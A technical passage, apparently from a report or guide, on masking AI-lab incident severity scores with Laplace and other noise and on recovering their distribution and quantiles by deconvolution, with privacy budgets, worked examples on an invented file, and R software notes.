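With t = 30 and δ = 0.05, b is 10.0, the scale in the invented file. For uniform noise the rule gives c = t/(1 − δ). For normal noise and δ = 0.05 it gives σ = t/1.96. (Ghatak and Roy's paper has t/1.65, but that is the value for δ = 0.1.)

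The rule describes the noise before anyone sees the masked score, so it can overstate the protection of a particular record, as Ghatak and colleagues showed in 2022. They drew true scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set t = 1 and δ = 0.1, which gives b = 0.434. Over all records, the true score is more than 1 away from the masked score 10% of the time. But when the masked score is 0, the chance is only 4.5%, because most true scores are near 0 and a masked 0 usually comes from one of them plus a small amount of noise.

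The problem is worse in the invented file, because its true scores cannot be negative. The rule suggests a 5% chance that the true score is more than 30 points from the masked one. But if the masked score is 30, the true score can be that far away only if it is above 60, and the chance of that is 0.3%. Ghatak and Roy had already noted that masking is weaker near a known limit of the scale, and said they knew of no solution.

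Ghatak and colleagues replaced the rule with a measure that conditions on the published value. For each possible masked score z, the lab calculates the probability that the true score lies within t of it,

P(|X − Z| < t | Z = z),

and finds the z for which this probability is highest. The measure is the smallest t at which that highest probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. They divide it by the standard deviation of the true scores, so that labs can compare files with different scales. A larger value means better protection. The lab can calculate the measure from its own records, by weighting each true score by the density of the noise that would turn it into z.

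This calculation assumes that the reader knows how the true scores are distributed, which is the right assumption here because the lab publishes the masked file so that outsiders can work out that distribution.

In the invented file, masking is weakest at a masked score of about 10, where the true score has a 90% chance of being within 10 points (about half a standard deviation) of the masked score. The 2018 rule would have put that distance at 23 points.

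Ghatak and colleagues then searched for the best gamma noise. They required that, for every masked score, the true score have at least a 10% chance of being more than 0.75 standard deviations away. For each shape k from 0 to 1, they found the smallest scale that met this requirement, then chose the shape and scale with the smallest expected error in the recovered density. The noise affects that error through the integral of 1/|φ(s)|² over the frequencies the outsider uses, where φ is the noise's characteristic function.

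Ghatak and colleagues compared noise shapes on four simulated files of 1,000 records. Laplace noise was best for exponential and Laplace-distributed scores. The best gamma shape parameter was 0.8 for normal scores and 0.95 for uniform scores. Over 500 repetitions, the best gamma noise reduced the average squared error of the recovered distribution function by 15% for normal scores and 10% for uniform scores, compared with Laplace noise. Ghatak and colleagues questioned whether this improvement was significant. For a lab, the gain probably doesn't justify the extra complexity, especially if its scores are roughly exponential, like those in the invented file.

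The search is more useful as a guide to the scale. For exponential scores with mean 1, it gave b = 1.11. The scores in the invented file have a mean of 20, so the same standard would require b of about 22, more than twice the value in the example.

*Disclosure Risk vs Data Utility* (National Institute of Statistical Sciences, 2001) suggests another way to judge the noise, by comparing a snooper who knows which masked value belongs to the target with one who knows only the average of the masked file. Once the variance of the noise roughly equals the variance of the true scores, the target's masked value is no better a guess than the average. In the invented file, this requires b of about 14. However, the comparison holds only for a typical record, because the average would be a very poor guess for the worst incident.

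### From the scale to a privacy budget

None of these measures limits what a reader can learn in every case, whatever the reader already knows. Local differential privacy does, and for Laplace noise the budget is easy to work out. Moving the true score from x to x′ changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most e^(|x − x′|/b). The largest possible move is the full range of the scores, so

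ε = (highest possible score − lowest possible score) / b.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the general rule behind this formula in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The rule sets b to the largest change that one record can cause in the published value, divided by ε. For a single published score, that change can be the whole range.

Uncapped scores have no finite ε, and a cap of 100 with b = 10 gives ε = 10. This is a weak privacy guarantee, though some large deployments have had weaker ones. Apple used ε = 14 for the noise that iOS 10.1.1 added on users' devices. With the same cap, ε = 1 would require b = 100, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 141 points, seven times that of the true scores.

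The standards above lead to very different amounts of noise for the invented file:

| Requirement | b | ε if scores are capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of draws within 30 points | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of noise equal to that of true scores | 14 | 7.1 |
| For every masked score, at least a 10% chance that the true score is more than 15 points away | 22 | 4.5 |
| ε = 1 | 100 | 1 |

A lower cap gives a smaller ε for the same noise. In the invented file, about 5% of true scores exceed 60, so capping at 60 would leave the 90th percentile unchanged and reduce ε from 10 to 6. But, like top coding, the cap would hide how scores above 60 are distributed.

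Even when the scores have a cap, Laplace noise is the only one of the four kinds with a finite ε. With uniform noise, some masked scores are possible under one true score and impossible under another. With normal noise, the ratio of the masked score's densities under two different true scores grows without limit as the masked score moves outward. Gamma noise with a shape below 1 has infinite density at zero, so a masked score extremely close to x is vastly more likely if the true score is x than if it is another value. Some weaker definitions of privacy allow normal noise. Gong (2020), in *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy*, notes that the US Census Bureau used one of them for its 2020 redistricting data.

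Budgets add up when a lab publishes the same records more than once with fresh noise each time. If it publishes its 2026 incident scores with ε = 4 and publishes them again a year later with new noise and ε = 4, the total is 8. It can avoid this by republishing the original masked scores.

### The case for disclosing the law

An outsider who doesn't know the noise law cannot correct for it. Gong shows how badly uncorrected noise can distort a regression in which both variables contain Laplace noise. The true slope is 4, the explanatory variable has a variance of 10, and the noise in it has a variance of 32. An analyst who ignores the noise would get a slope of about 0.95 however many observations there were, because the estimate shrinks by a factor of 10/(10 + 32). In Gong's simulations, confidence regions that ignored the noise rarely contained the true values. Regions that accounted for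 the mechanism were larger but recovered the true values better.

Guessing the noise scale b can produce a worse estimate than ignoring the noise. In the invented file, the true 90th percentile is 46. An outsider who treated the masked scores as real would estimate 51, while one who knew the noise was Laplace but assumed b = 15 instead of 10 would estimate 38. The correction grows with the square of b, so the second outsider's correction would be more than twice as large as it should be.

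Disclosure also lets outsiders check whether the noise matches the lab's description. If true scores cannot be negative and the noise is Laplace, the distances of the negative masked scores below zero follow an exponential distribution with mean b, whatever the distribution of the true scores. The invented file has about 67 negative masked scores, so an outsider could estimate b with a standard error of about 1.2. If a lab said that b was 10 but the average distance was 4, either the noise or its description would be wrong. This check requires the lab to publish negative values instead of rounding them up to zero.

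If the lab also claims a privacy budget, ε, outsiders can calculate it from the noise law and the cap. NIST, the US standards agency, finalized guidelines in 2025 to help organizations assess such claims.

With differential privacy, the lab can publish the masking rule without weakening the guarantee, because the definition assumes the reader knows the rule. Gong contrasts this with older methods whose protection relied partly on secrecy. Agencies that swapped values between records often did not disclose how many they swapped or which variables they used. The Census Bureau later attacked its own 2010 tables using public data and correctly reconstructed records for as many as 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

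A lab that discloses the noise law still has to keep the random draws secret, along with the seed of the random number generator, because anyone who has them can subtract the noise from every score.

### The case for secrecy

The National Institute of Statistical Sciences warned that publishing the variance of the noise could help a snooper as well as an honest analyst. Suppose a competitor knows that an incident was at the 90th percentile of the lab's file. In the invented file, the competitor would estimate its score as 51 from the masked data alone, but could correct this to about 46 if it knew b. An analyst recovering quantiles needs the same correction, so a lab cannot enable that without also helping a competitor who knows a record's rank.

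However, the Institute itself noted that a snooper with experience of similar data could estimate the variance of the noise, even if the law is kept secret. If the masked scores have a variance of 600 and similar incident files have a variance of about 400, the noise probably has a variance of about 200, which means b = 10 for Laplace noise. A reader who suspects Laplace noise can also work out b from the negative masked scores. Because secrecy would mislead ordinary readers and only slow down a determined snooper, a lab that wants its quantiles to be usable should disclose the law and get its protection from a larger b.

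### Multiple imputation

A lab could also do the correction itself and publish data that outsiders can analyze without knowing the noise law. Klein and Sinha (2013), in *Statistical Analysis of Noise Multiplied Data Using Multiple Imputation*, developed such a method at the US Census Bureau for data multiplied by random noise. Multiplying a dollar loss by noise adds noise to its logarithm, so the method fits the logarithmic scores described earlier.

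The method treats the noise as missing data. The agency assumes a model for the true values, such as an exponential or lognormal distribution with unknown parameters, and then repeats three steps:

1. It draws plausible parameters for the model, given the masked values.
2. For each record, it draws a plausible noise factor, given the masked value and these parameters.
3. It divides each masked value by its noise factor, which produces one imputed copy of the file.

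The user analyzes each copy as if it were the original and averages the results. The spread between copies shows how much uncertainty the noise adds. With m copies, the estimated variance of the averaged result is

V + (1 + 1/m)·B,

where V is the average of the variances that the user calculates within each copy, and B is the variance of the estimates between copies.

Klein and Sinha tested the method with samples of 100 values, five copies and 5,000 simulated datasets per setting. They estimated means, the variance of a normal distribution, and the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution. The estimates were generally only slightly less accurate than those from a full analysis using the noise law. Users need only standard software, and the agency can keep the law secret, which Klein and Sinha saw as an extra layer of protection.

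The main weakness is the reliance on a model, which Klein and Sinha acknowledge may lead to incorrect conclusions if it is wrong. This is a serious problem for severity scores because no one knows their distribution, and the upper quantiles depend heavily on it. If a lab assumed exponential scores but its worst incidents were more extreme than that model predicts, the imputed copies would tend to understate the 99th percentile, and outsiders with only the copies would be unlikely to notice.

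The agency makes the copies from the masked values, the noise law and the model, without using the true values. A lab could therefore publish the masked file and the law, and add imputed copies for readers who want something simpler. Anyone who doubted the lab's model could make new copies with a different one.

### Recovering an undisclosed noise law

Related measurements can reveal a noise law that the lab has kept secret. The simplest case is a lab that publishes the same records twice with fresh noise each time, in a form that lets readers match them. The difference between the two masked scores is

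Z₁ − Z₂ = (X + Y₁) − (X + Y₂) = Y₁ − Y₂.

Subtracting one independently noised copy of a score from another cancels the true score, so an outsider can study the noise directly. The characteristic function of the difference is the squared modulus of the noise's characteristic function. Laplace and normal noise are symmetric and have positive characteristic functions, so the square root gives the noise law. An outsider who already knows that the noise is Laplace can estimate its scale b from the variance of the differences, which equals 4b². With 400 records, the standard error of b is about 5%.

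*On deconvolution with repeated measurements* (2008) shows that, under suitable conditions, even a few repeated measurements per record let estimators perform about as well as they would if the noise law were known.

Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy (2020), in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals*, proved that the two measurements need not be of the same quantity. A lab might publish a masked severity score and a masked estimate of the financial loss for each incident. If it draws the two noises independently, any dependence between the masked columns must come from the true values. They showed that this is enough to determine both the distribution of the true values and the noise law, apart from a shift. Knowing that the noise averages zero determines the shift too.

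The theorem makes no assumption about the noise, but it requires the two true values to depend on each other in a particular way and their distributions to have lighter tails than the normal distribution. Capped scores meet the tail condition, but the exponential scores in the invented file do not, so the theorem does not cover them.

The threat also has practical limits. The error of Gassiat and colleagues' estimator shrinks slowly, roughly as an inverse power of the logarithm of the number of records, and they left an efficient and stable implementation to future work. *A nonparametric statistical method for deconvolving densities* (2025) points out that if the lab publishes only one masked score per record, an outsider has to assume something about either the noise or the true scores. But that assumption may be easy to make for severity scores, since a reader who knows that they start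 at zero and guesses that the noise is Laplace can estimate b from the negative values.

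## Recovering the quantiles from the masked scores

An outsider has the masked scores, the noise law, and whatever the lab has disclosed about the range of the true scores. Recovering the quantiles takes five steps:

1. Confirm that the lab published Z = X + Y as it stood, without clipping, rounding or redrawing. Other masking rules need other formulas.
2. Estimate the distribution of the masked scores from the file.
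3. Undo the noise, which gives an estimate of the distribution function of the true scores.
4. Repair any part of that estimate that is impossible, such as a share above 100%.
5. Find the score at which the function reaches each wanted share. If the lab masked logarithms, convert the result back.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step.

### From the convolution equation to a short formula

The starting point is the convolution equation, H(z) = ∫ G(z − y) f(y) dy, where G and H are the distribution functions of the true and masked scores and f is the density of the noise. Differentiating both sides gives the same equation for the densities,

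h(z) = ∫ g(z − y) f(y) dy,

where g is the density of the true scores and h that of the masked scores.

Write φ_X, φ_Y and φ_Z for the characteristic functions of X, Y and Z. Because X and Y are independent, φ_Z(s) = φ_X(s)·φ_Y(s). If φ_Y is never zero, the outsider can divide by it and transform back:

g(x) = (1/2π) ∫ e^(−isx) · φ_Z(s)/φ_Y(s) ds.

For Laplace noise, 1/φ_Y(s) is 1 + b²s², so the integral splits into two parts. The first part is h(x). The second contains the factor s², and differentiating e^(−isx) twice multiplies it by −s², so this part equals −b² times the second derivative of h. Therefore g = h − b²h″, and adding up from the bottom of the scale to x gives

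G(x) = H(x) − b²·h′(x).

The true distribution function is the masked distribution function minus b² times the slope of the masked density. Where that density is falling, more records lie just below x than just above it, so the noise moves more records up past x than down past it. The share of masked scores at or below x is therefore too low, and the formula raises it. Where the density is rising, the correction has the opposite sign.

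The formula also works when many records have the same score. If a share p of the records have a score of exactly 0, the slope of the masked density drops suddenly by p/b² at 0, and the recovered function jumps by p there.

Normal noise has no such short formula. With standard deviation σ, 1/φ_Y(s) is e^(σ²s²/2), which expands into infinitely many powers of s. Higher powers require higher derivatives of the masked density, and high derivatives are very hard to estimate from a few hundred scores.

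### The formula applied to the invented file

In the invented file, the true scores are exponential with mean 20 and the noise is Laplace with b = 10. For scores above 0, the masked distribution function is

H(x) = 1 − (4/3)e^(−x/20) + (1/2)e^(−x/10),

and for scores below 0 it is (1/6)e^(x/10). Differentiating twice gives the slope of the masked density above 0,

h′(x) = −(1/300)e^(−x/20) + (1/200)e^(−x/10).

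Multiplying by b² = 100 turns the two coefficients into −1/3 and 1/2. Subtracting the result from H cancels the second exponential and reduces the coefficient of the first from 4/3 to 1:

G(x) = 1 − e^(−x/20).

This is exactly the distribution function of the true scores. Below 0, b²h′ equals H, so the formula returns zero, as it should.

The table applies the formula at the true quantiles:

| Score x | Masked share at or below x | b² × slope of masked density | Recovered share |
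|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 20.5% | +10.5% | 10% |
| 5.8 | 28.1% | +3.1% | 25% |
| 13.9 | 45.8% | −4.2% | 50% |
| 27.7 | 69.8% | −5.2% | 75% |
| 46.1 | 87.2% | −2.8% | 90% |
| 92.1 | 98.7% | −0.3% | 99% |

The correction closes the gaps between masked and true quantiles shown earlier, such as the one at the 90th percentile, where the masked score is 51.2 and the true score is 46.1. The masked density peaks at a score of 8.1, where its slope is zero and so is the correction. One third of the scores lie below 8.1 in both distributions, so masking lowers every quantile below the 33rd percentile and raises every quantile above it.

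These figures are for an infinitely large file. With 400 records, the outsider has to estimate H and h′, which introduces random error.

### Why the outsider has to smooth

The distribution function of a real file is a step function that rises by 1/400 at each masked score and is flat in between, so it has no slope to measure. The outsider needs a smooth curve through the steps, and a result on privacy noise shows how to build one without adding bias from the masking itself.

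Calmon, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Functions of Private Statistics in Postprocessing*, considered a single statistic q published with Laplace noise as q̃. They proved that for a twice-differentiable function F that grows no faster than a polynomial,

F(q̃) − b²·F″(q̃)

has an expected value of exactly F(q), and that no essentially different estimator has this property. The proof uses the same Fourier division as above. For example, the square of a true score has the unbiased estimate Z² − 2b², which subtracts the variance of the noise.

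To estimate the distribution function at x, the outsider wants to know whether each record's true score X is at or below x. The indicator for this is 1 up to x and 0 beyond it, and the theorem does not cover functions with such a step. No other function of Z has this step as its average over the Laplace noise either, because any such average changes continuously with the true score.

The solution is to replace the step with a smooth slope. Let N be the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and N′ its density, and let w be the bandwidth, which sets how gradual the slope is. The function N((x − X)/w) is close to 1 when X is well below x and close to 0 when X is well above it. Applying the theorem to this function and averaging over the n records gives

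Ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σ [ N(u_i) + (b²/w²)·u_i·N′(u_i) ], where u_i = (x − Z_i)/w.

If `z` holds the masked scores, two lines of R compute it:

`u <- (x - z)/w`
`mean(pnorm(u) + (b/w)^2 * u * dnorm(u))`

*Deconvoluting Kernel Density Estimation and Regression for Locally Differentially Private Data* (Farokhi, 2020) established the matching property for densities. Averaged over the noise, the corrected estimate equals the estimate from smoothing the unmasked records. The only remaining bias comes from the smoothing. A smaller w reduces this bias but increases random error, because the correction contains the factor b²/w².

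### The deconvolution kernel estimator

The formula for Ĝ is a special case of a method that works with many kinds of noise. Hall and Lahiri (2008), in *Estimation of Distributions, Moments and Quantiles in Deconvolution Problems*, set it out for any symmetric noise whose characteristic function is never zero:

1. Choose a kernel K, which is a smoothing curve with a total area of 1, and a bandwidth w.
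2. For each score x on a fine grid, calculate Ĝ(x) as the average of L(x − Z_i) over the masked scores, where L(v) = 1/2 + (1/2π) ∫ [sin(sv)/s]·[K*(ws)/φ_Y(s)] ds and K* is the Fourier transform of K.
3. Replace each value of Ĝ with the highest value reached at or below that score, so that the function never falls.
4. For each wanted share, take the score at which the new function first passes it.

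The factor K*(ws) shrinks at high frequencies, where dividing by φ_Y would otherwise amplify sampling error without limit. With a normal kernel and Laplace noise, the integral in the second step reduces to the formula in the previous section.

The third step is always necessary for Laplace noise with a normal kernel, because the estimate must fall at the top of the scale, although Ghatak and Roy never saw their Laplace estimate fall in simulations. Each record's term rises above 1 and then falls back to it. More than √(1 + w²/b²) bandwidths above the largest masked score, every term is falling, so the estimate exceeds 100% and is falling too. More than the same distance below the smallest masked score, the estimate is negative and falling. Hall and Lahiri's repair keeps upward errors in the estimated shares and discards downward ones, so it tends to make the quantiles slightly too low.

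#### Choosing the bandwidth

Hall and Lahiri's rule first estimates the variance of the true scores by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the masked scores. In the invented file this is 600 − 200 = 400. The rule then treats the true scores as normal with that variance and sets w to minimize the approximate total squared error of Ĝ. With a normal kernel and 400 records, w is about 6.3 points.

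The next table shows how much bias this bandwidth and a larger one leave in the invented file, with random error set aside:

| Quantile | True | w = 6.3 | w = 10 | Masked, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −5.1 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| 90% | 46.1 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| 99% | 92.1 | 93.1 | 94.6 | 97.8 |

With w = 6.3, the correction removes about four fifths of the error at the 90th percentile and about half at the median. With w = 10, it barely improves the median. The estimate of the 10th percentile remains poor in both cases because smoothing spreads scores across the limit at 0.

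If the true scores form two groups, such as trivial glitches and serious failures, the assumption of normality can lead to too large a bandwidth, which blurs the groups together. In one of Hall and Lahiri's simulations, with 100 scores from a distribution with two humps, the rule's bandwidths averaged about 0.33, although the best was 0.21. *Adaptive quantile estimation in deconvolution with unknown error distribution* (2013) develops a way to choose the bandwidth from the data and also covers noise whose law the outsider has to estimate. It describes Hall and Lahiri's work as the only earlier treatment of quantiles in deconvolution.

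Rules designed for densities are less suitable, because a density usually needs more smoothing than a distribution function. For the invented file, a standard density rule that also assumes normal true scores would give a w of about 9.8, which would put the 90th percentile at 48.4 and the median at 15.7.

#### Quantiles for one kind of incident

Outsiders may also want quantiles for a subset of the records, such as incidents involving autonomous agents. The lab could publish a yes-or-no flag next to each masked score and flip some of the flags at random. Xiong, Chen and Fan (2026), in *De-biased Distribution Estimation for Locally Differential Private Survival Data*, studied similar medical data, where Laplace noise masks the logarithm of a patient's follow-up time and random flips mask whether the event occurred. They correct for both kinds of noise at once by weighting each record.

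Suppose the lab flips each flag with probability 0.1. A record with a published "yes" gets a weight of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125, and one with a published "no" gets (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. Averaged over the flips, the weight is 1 for a record whose true flag is "yes" and 0 for one whose true flag is "no". The outsider multiplies each record's term in Ĝ by its weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of n. Publishing the flipped flag adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the privacy budget, and the correction adds nothing more because it uses only published values.

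### Ghatak and Roy's closed forms

Ghatak and Roy derived formulas for three kinds of noise, all from a normal kernel. They set the bandwidth with Silverman's rule of thumb, a standard choice for smoothing data without noise. The rule gives a bandwidth of about 6.6 points for the invented file.

Their Laplace formula is identical to Ĝ once its integral is simplified. In simulations with 2,000 scores from a Laplace distribution of scale 1,000, they found that most of the error was bias, and they left its correction to future work. Smoothing explains nearly all of this bias. Where the upper tail of the true scores is exponential with mean m, a normal kernel moves each quantile outward by about w²/(2m). For the 90th percentile under their mildest noise, this predicts a shift of about 29 points, and the average shift in their simulations was 31. With 10,000 scores, the predicted shift is 15 and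 the simulated shift is 13. An outsider can reduce the bias by choosing a smaller w, but this increases the random error.

For normal noise with standard deviation σ, the formula is

Ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σ N( (x − Z_i)/√(w² − σ²) ),

which requires w to be larger than σ. Ghatak and Roy described this restriction as a weakness, but the problem is worse than that. The formula adds further smoothing to the masked scores and removes nothing. On average it returns the true distribution blurred by a normal curve of width w, while the masked file is blurred only by the smaller width σ. An outsider would have less bias by reading quantiles directly from the masked file. For normal noise it is better to use Hall and Lahiri's general formula with a kernel whose Fourier transform is exactly zero beyond some frequency, since w can then be smaller than σ. Even so, only the broad shape of the distribution is recoverable.

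The uniform formula needs no Fourier transform. If the noise is uniform with total width a, the masked density at z is the share of true scores within a/2 of z, divided by a:

h(z) = [ G(z + a/2) − G(z − a/2) ] / a.

Rearranging gives G(x) in terms of h and G(x − a), the value of G one noise width lower. Repeating this produces the series described earlier, a·h(x − a/2) + a·h(x − 3a/2) + …, which stops once the remaining points lie below every possible masked score.

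When severity scores start at 0, the series can be very short. The uniform noise considered earlier for the invented file was about 63 points wide, so any score below 63 needs only one term. For example, the share of true scores at or below 46.1 is 63.2 times the masked density at 14.5. Uniform noise is therefore more usable than one would expect from its zeros in the frequency domain. But the factor of 63.2 also multiplies any error in the estimated density, and the estimated share can still fall as the score rises.

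Ghatak and Roy tested the methods on real data, a file of 445 student marks. The true 90th percentile was 827, but the estimates were 880 with Laplace noise and 889 with uniform noise, both too high by more than half a standard deviation of the marks. The median estimates were much closer, at 694 and 695 against a true value of 700.

### Maximum likelihood

Another approach needs neither the bandwidth nor the repairs. The outsider looks for the distribution of true scores that would make the published file most probable, without assuming a particular shape. This is the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate. Because it is a proper distribution, its cumulative shares never fall as the score rises and always stay between 0 and 100%.

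With Laplace noise on a bounded scale, the search can be limited to distributions on a known, finite set of scores. General theory shows that some best-fitting distribution puts all its weight on at most n scores, but it does not identify those scores. *Statistical Properties of Nonparametric MLE under Laplace Noise* (Xiong, Ju and Rao, 2026) proves that, in this setting, the estimate puts weight only on the masked scores, after any outside the allowed range are moved to the nearest limit.

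The reason is the pointed shape of the Laplace density. The gain in likelihood from putting a little weight at a score x is a sum of terms proportional to e^(−|Z_i − x|/b), one for each masked score. Between two neighboring masked scores, every term curves upward, so their sum does too and is highest at an end of the interval. The best places for weight are therefore the masked scores or the limits next to them.

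Only the weights remain unknown. Xiong and colleagues find them with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Move masked scores outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. The distinct values that result are the candidate true scores.
2. Give every candidate the same weight.
3. Divide each masked score among the candidates, in proportion to each candidate's weight times the noise density at the distance between the two.
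4. Set each candidate's new weight to the average share it received.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the likelihood hardly improves.
6. Add up the weights from the lowest candidate upward. Each quantile is the candidate at which the total reaches the wanted share.

Suppose a file has three masked scores, −4, 12 and 30, with b = 10 and an allowed range of 0 to 100. The candidates are 0, 12 and 30, each with a starting weight of one third. The masked score of −4 is 4, 16 and 34 points from the candidates, so the method assigns 74% of it to 0, 22% to 12 and 4% to 30. After the other two scores are divided in the same way, the weights become 33, 35 and 32%. With further rounds, they settle at 30, 39 and 31%. Xiong and colleagues proved that there is only one best set of weights, so the starting weights do not matter as long as they are all positive.

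In the invented file, the roughly 67 negative masked scores all move to 0, which leaves about 334 candidates. The outsider can use the largest masked score as the missing upper limit, because weight above that score always fits worse than weight at it.

The estimated distribution is a step function, and its steps are easy to misread. Xiong and colleagues simulated files of 50 to 2,000 records, including some in which the true scores took only three values. The estimate typically put weight on many more than three values, and the number of values grew with the size of the file. A large step at 20 therefore does not show that many incidents scored exactly 20, and weight at 0 does not prove that there were many harmless incidents.

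The rule about candidates also holds for other noise densities that are finite at zero and fall along a convex curve on each side of it. The normal density is rounded at its peak, so the best-fitting scores may lie between the masked ones, and the outsider should use a fine grid of candidates instead. The method fails for two-sided gamma noise with a shape parameter below 1 because that density is infinite at zero. Putting any weight on a masked score then makes the likelihood infinite, so no best estimate exists.

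### Which method to use

For Laplace noise and quantiles in the middle of the scale, the kernel formula is the simplest choice. It is quick to compute, and anyone can check it in a spreadsheet. It also suits an outsider studying the lab's own file, because the formula's average over the noise is a smoothed version of that file's distribution function, even if the records are not i.i.d.

Maximum likelihood is better than the kernel method near a known limit, because the kernel method smooths across the boundary. For example, maximum likelihood would never put the 10th percentile of the invented file below 0. It is also better for scores between 0 and 100 that cluster at either end. However, with maximum likelihood the outsider cannot easily trace how one masked score affects a quantile.

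It makes sense to compute both. If one method puts the 90th percentile at 47 and the other at 55, the outsider cannot tell from the file alone which is more accurate and should report the range. The outsider can also check the recovered distribution by drawing scores from it, adding fresh noise from the disclosed law, and comparing the result with the published file. A clear mismatch points to a mistake in the calculation, too much smoothing, or a masking rule that differs from the lab's description.

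### Software

The R package *decon* covers the kernel method for normal and Laplace noise. *Deconvolution Estimation in Measurement Error Models* (Wang and Wang, 2011) describes its function `DeconCdf`, which estimates the distribution function directly. The outsider still has to make the estimate non-decreasing and read off the quantiles. The package is fast enough for this use, since the slower of two algorithms in Wang and Wang's tests took 1.4 seconds to estimate a density at 1,024 points from 20,000 scores with Laplace noise. Version 1.3-4 (Wang and Wang, 2021) is on CRAN, the main archive of R packages.

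For Laplace noise, the argument `sig` is the scale b, not the standard deviation, and confusing the two can cause large errors. For the invented file, entering the standard deviation of 14.1 instead of the scale of 10 would double the factor b² in the correction.

The other problem is that the package's rule-of-thumb bandwidth, (5b⁴/n)^(1/9), depends on the units of the scores. For the invented file, it gives 1.7 points. If the outsider first divides all scores by 20, so that the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and then converts the answer back, it gives 9.0 points. Wang and Wang warn that the rule can produce a "silly" bandwidth in small samples and recommend the package's two bootstrap selectors. Those selectors are designed to give the best density estimate, so for quantiles the outsider should also try smaller bandwidths.

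Two other R packages estimate densities, which the outsider would have to integrate to get a distribution function. Stirnemann, Samson and Comte's *deamer* accepts a known noise law, a separate sample of pure noise, or repeated measurements, and chooses the amount of smoothing automatically. *TimothyHyndman/deconvolve* (2019), on GitHub, provides kernel estimates and bandwidths. The EM algorithm needs no special package, since each iteration on 400 records uses a table of at most 400 by 400 numbers.

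## How accurate the recovered quantiles are

A recovered quantile can be wrong for two reasons. Smoothing biases it in a predictable direction, and the particular records and noise draws in the file add random error. The standard error measures the typical size of the random error. The root-mean-square error combines both; its square is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. All the errors here assume i.i.d. records, and related records carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Most of the errors are errors in the process quantile.

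### Bias against random error

The outsider controls the balance through the bandwidth w. With Laplace noise and a normal kernel, the bias of the estimated distribution function Ĝ(x) grows like w². If w is well below b, the variance is roughly

0.14 · b⁴ · h(x) / (n · w³),

where h is the density of the masked scores. Halving the bandwidth therefore cuts the bias to a quarter but can multiply the variance by eight.

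For the 90th percentile of the invented file, with 400 records and b = 10, the errors in severity points are:

| Bandwidth w | Bias | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 |

Without masking, the error would be 3.0 points, so masking at this strength adds about a third. The total error barely changes between w = 6.3, the value from Hall and Lahiri's rule, and w = 10. An outsider estimating the quantile of the lab's own 400 records has an error of about 3.2 points at w = 6.3, all of it from masking and smoothing, since the lab knows that quantile exactly.

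### How quickly more records help

With unmasked scores, the error shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many records halve it. Hall and Lahiri worked out when masked scores allow the same rate. Suppose the characteristic function of the noise, φ_Y(s), falls off like 1/|s|^r at high frequencies. The 1/√n rate for the distribution function as a whole requires

∫ 1/(s² · φ_Y(s)²) ds, from 1 to infinity,

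to be finite, which means r must be below 1/2. Laplace noise has r = 2.

Noise rough enough to meet this condition masks records poorly. Hall and Lahiri's example is the difference between two independent gamma variables, each with shape r/2. For r below 1, its density is infinite at zero. If a lab used this noise with r = 1/2 and the same standard deviation as in the invented file (14.1 points), 32% of the draws would lie within one point of zero and 11% within a tenth of a point, compared with 10% and 1% for Laplace noise. Smaller values of r leave even more records almost unmasked.

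For r above 1/2, Dattner, Reiß and Trabs derived the best possible rate in *Adaptive quantile estimation in deconvolution with unknown error distribution*. If the density of the true scores is positive at the quantile and has d derivatives around it, the error of the recovered quantile shrinks like

n^(−(d+1)/(2d+2r+1)).

No method can achieve a faster rate for every such distribution. With Laplace noise, the rate is n^(−(d+1)/(2d+5)). For d = 1 that is n^(−2/7), and halving the error takes about 11 times as many records. For d = 2 it is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as many. Derivatives beyond the first do not improve the rate with a normal kernel, so the formula for Ĝ has the n^(−2/7) rate however smooth the distribution of true scores is.

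When the noise causes most of the error, the noise scale b matters even more than the number of records n. Balancing the bias and variance above gives an error proportional to (b⁴/n)^(2/7), so doubling b increases the error as much as losing 15 of every 16 records. With mild noise, ordinary sampling error dominates, and the total error falls almost as fast as 1/√n.

An outsider may also want the joint distribution of two masked columns, such as severity and financial loss. Scricciolo (2026), in *Adaptive minimax multivariate L^1-deconvolution*, derived the best rate for this problem when the lab draws the noise for each column independently. With Laplace noise in both columns and one derivative in each direction, the overall error shrinks like n^(−1/5), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 32 times as many records.

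#### Slower recovery at the center

Hall and Lahiri also found that accuracy can depend on the part of the scale. If the true scores and the noise are both centered at zero, the distribution function can be harder to recover at zero than elsewhere, even with the best possible method. Here "center" means the point where the true distribution is least smooth, which need not be the median. For severity scores like those in the invented file, that point is the bottom of the scale, where the density jumps from zero to its highest value. With Laplace noise and a jump of this kind, Hall and Lahiri's rates are n^(−1/5) at the jump and n^(−2/7) away from it, so low quantiles are the hardest to recover with a kernel.

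In Hall and Lahiri's simulations with normal scores, which have no such jump, the median was still harder to recover than the 40th and 70th percentiles. Its downward bias was also larger than they had expected.

#### Normal noise

With normal noise, the error shrinks only like (log n)^(−(d+1)/2), where n is the number of records. For d = 1 this is 1/log n, so halving the error requires squaring the number of records, for example from 400 to 160,000.

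The reason is that sampling error in the characteristic function of the masked scores is about 1/√n at high frequencies. Once φ_Y(s) falls below that level, the file contains almost no usable information about detail at that frequency. The table shows the narrowest features that clear this threshold, for the two noise laws that keep 95% of draws within 30 points:

| Records | Laplace, b = 10 | Normal, σ = 15.3 |
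|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 points wide | 39 points wide |
| 10,000 | 6 points | 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2 points | 26 points |

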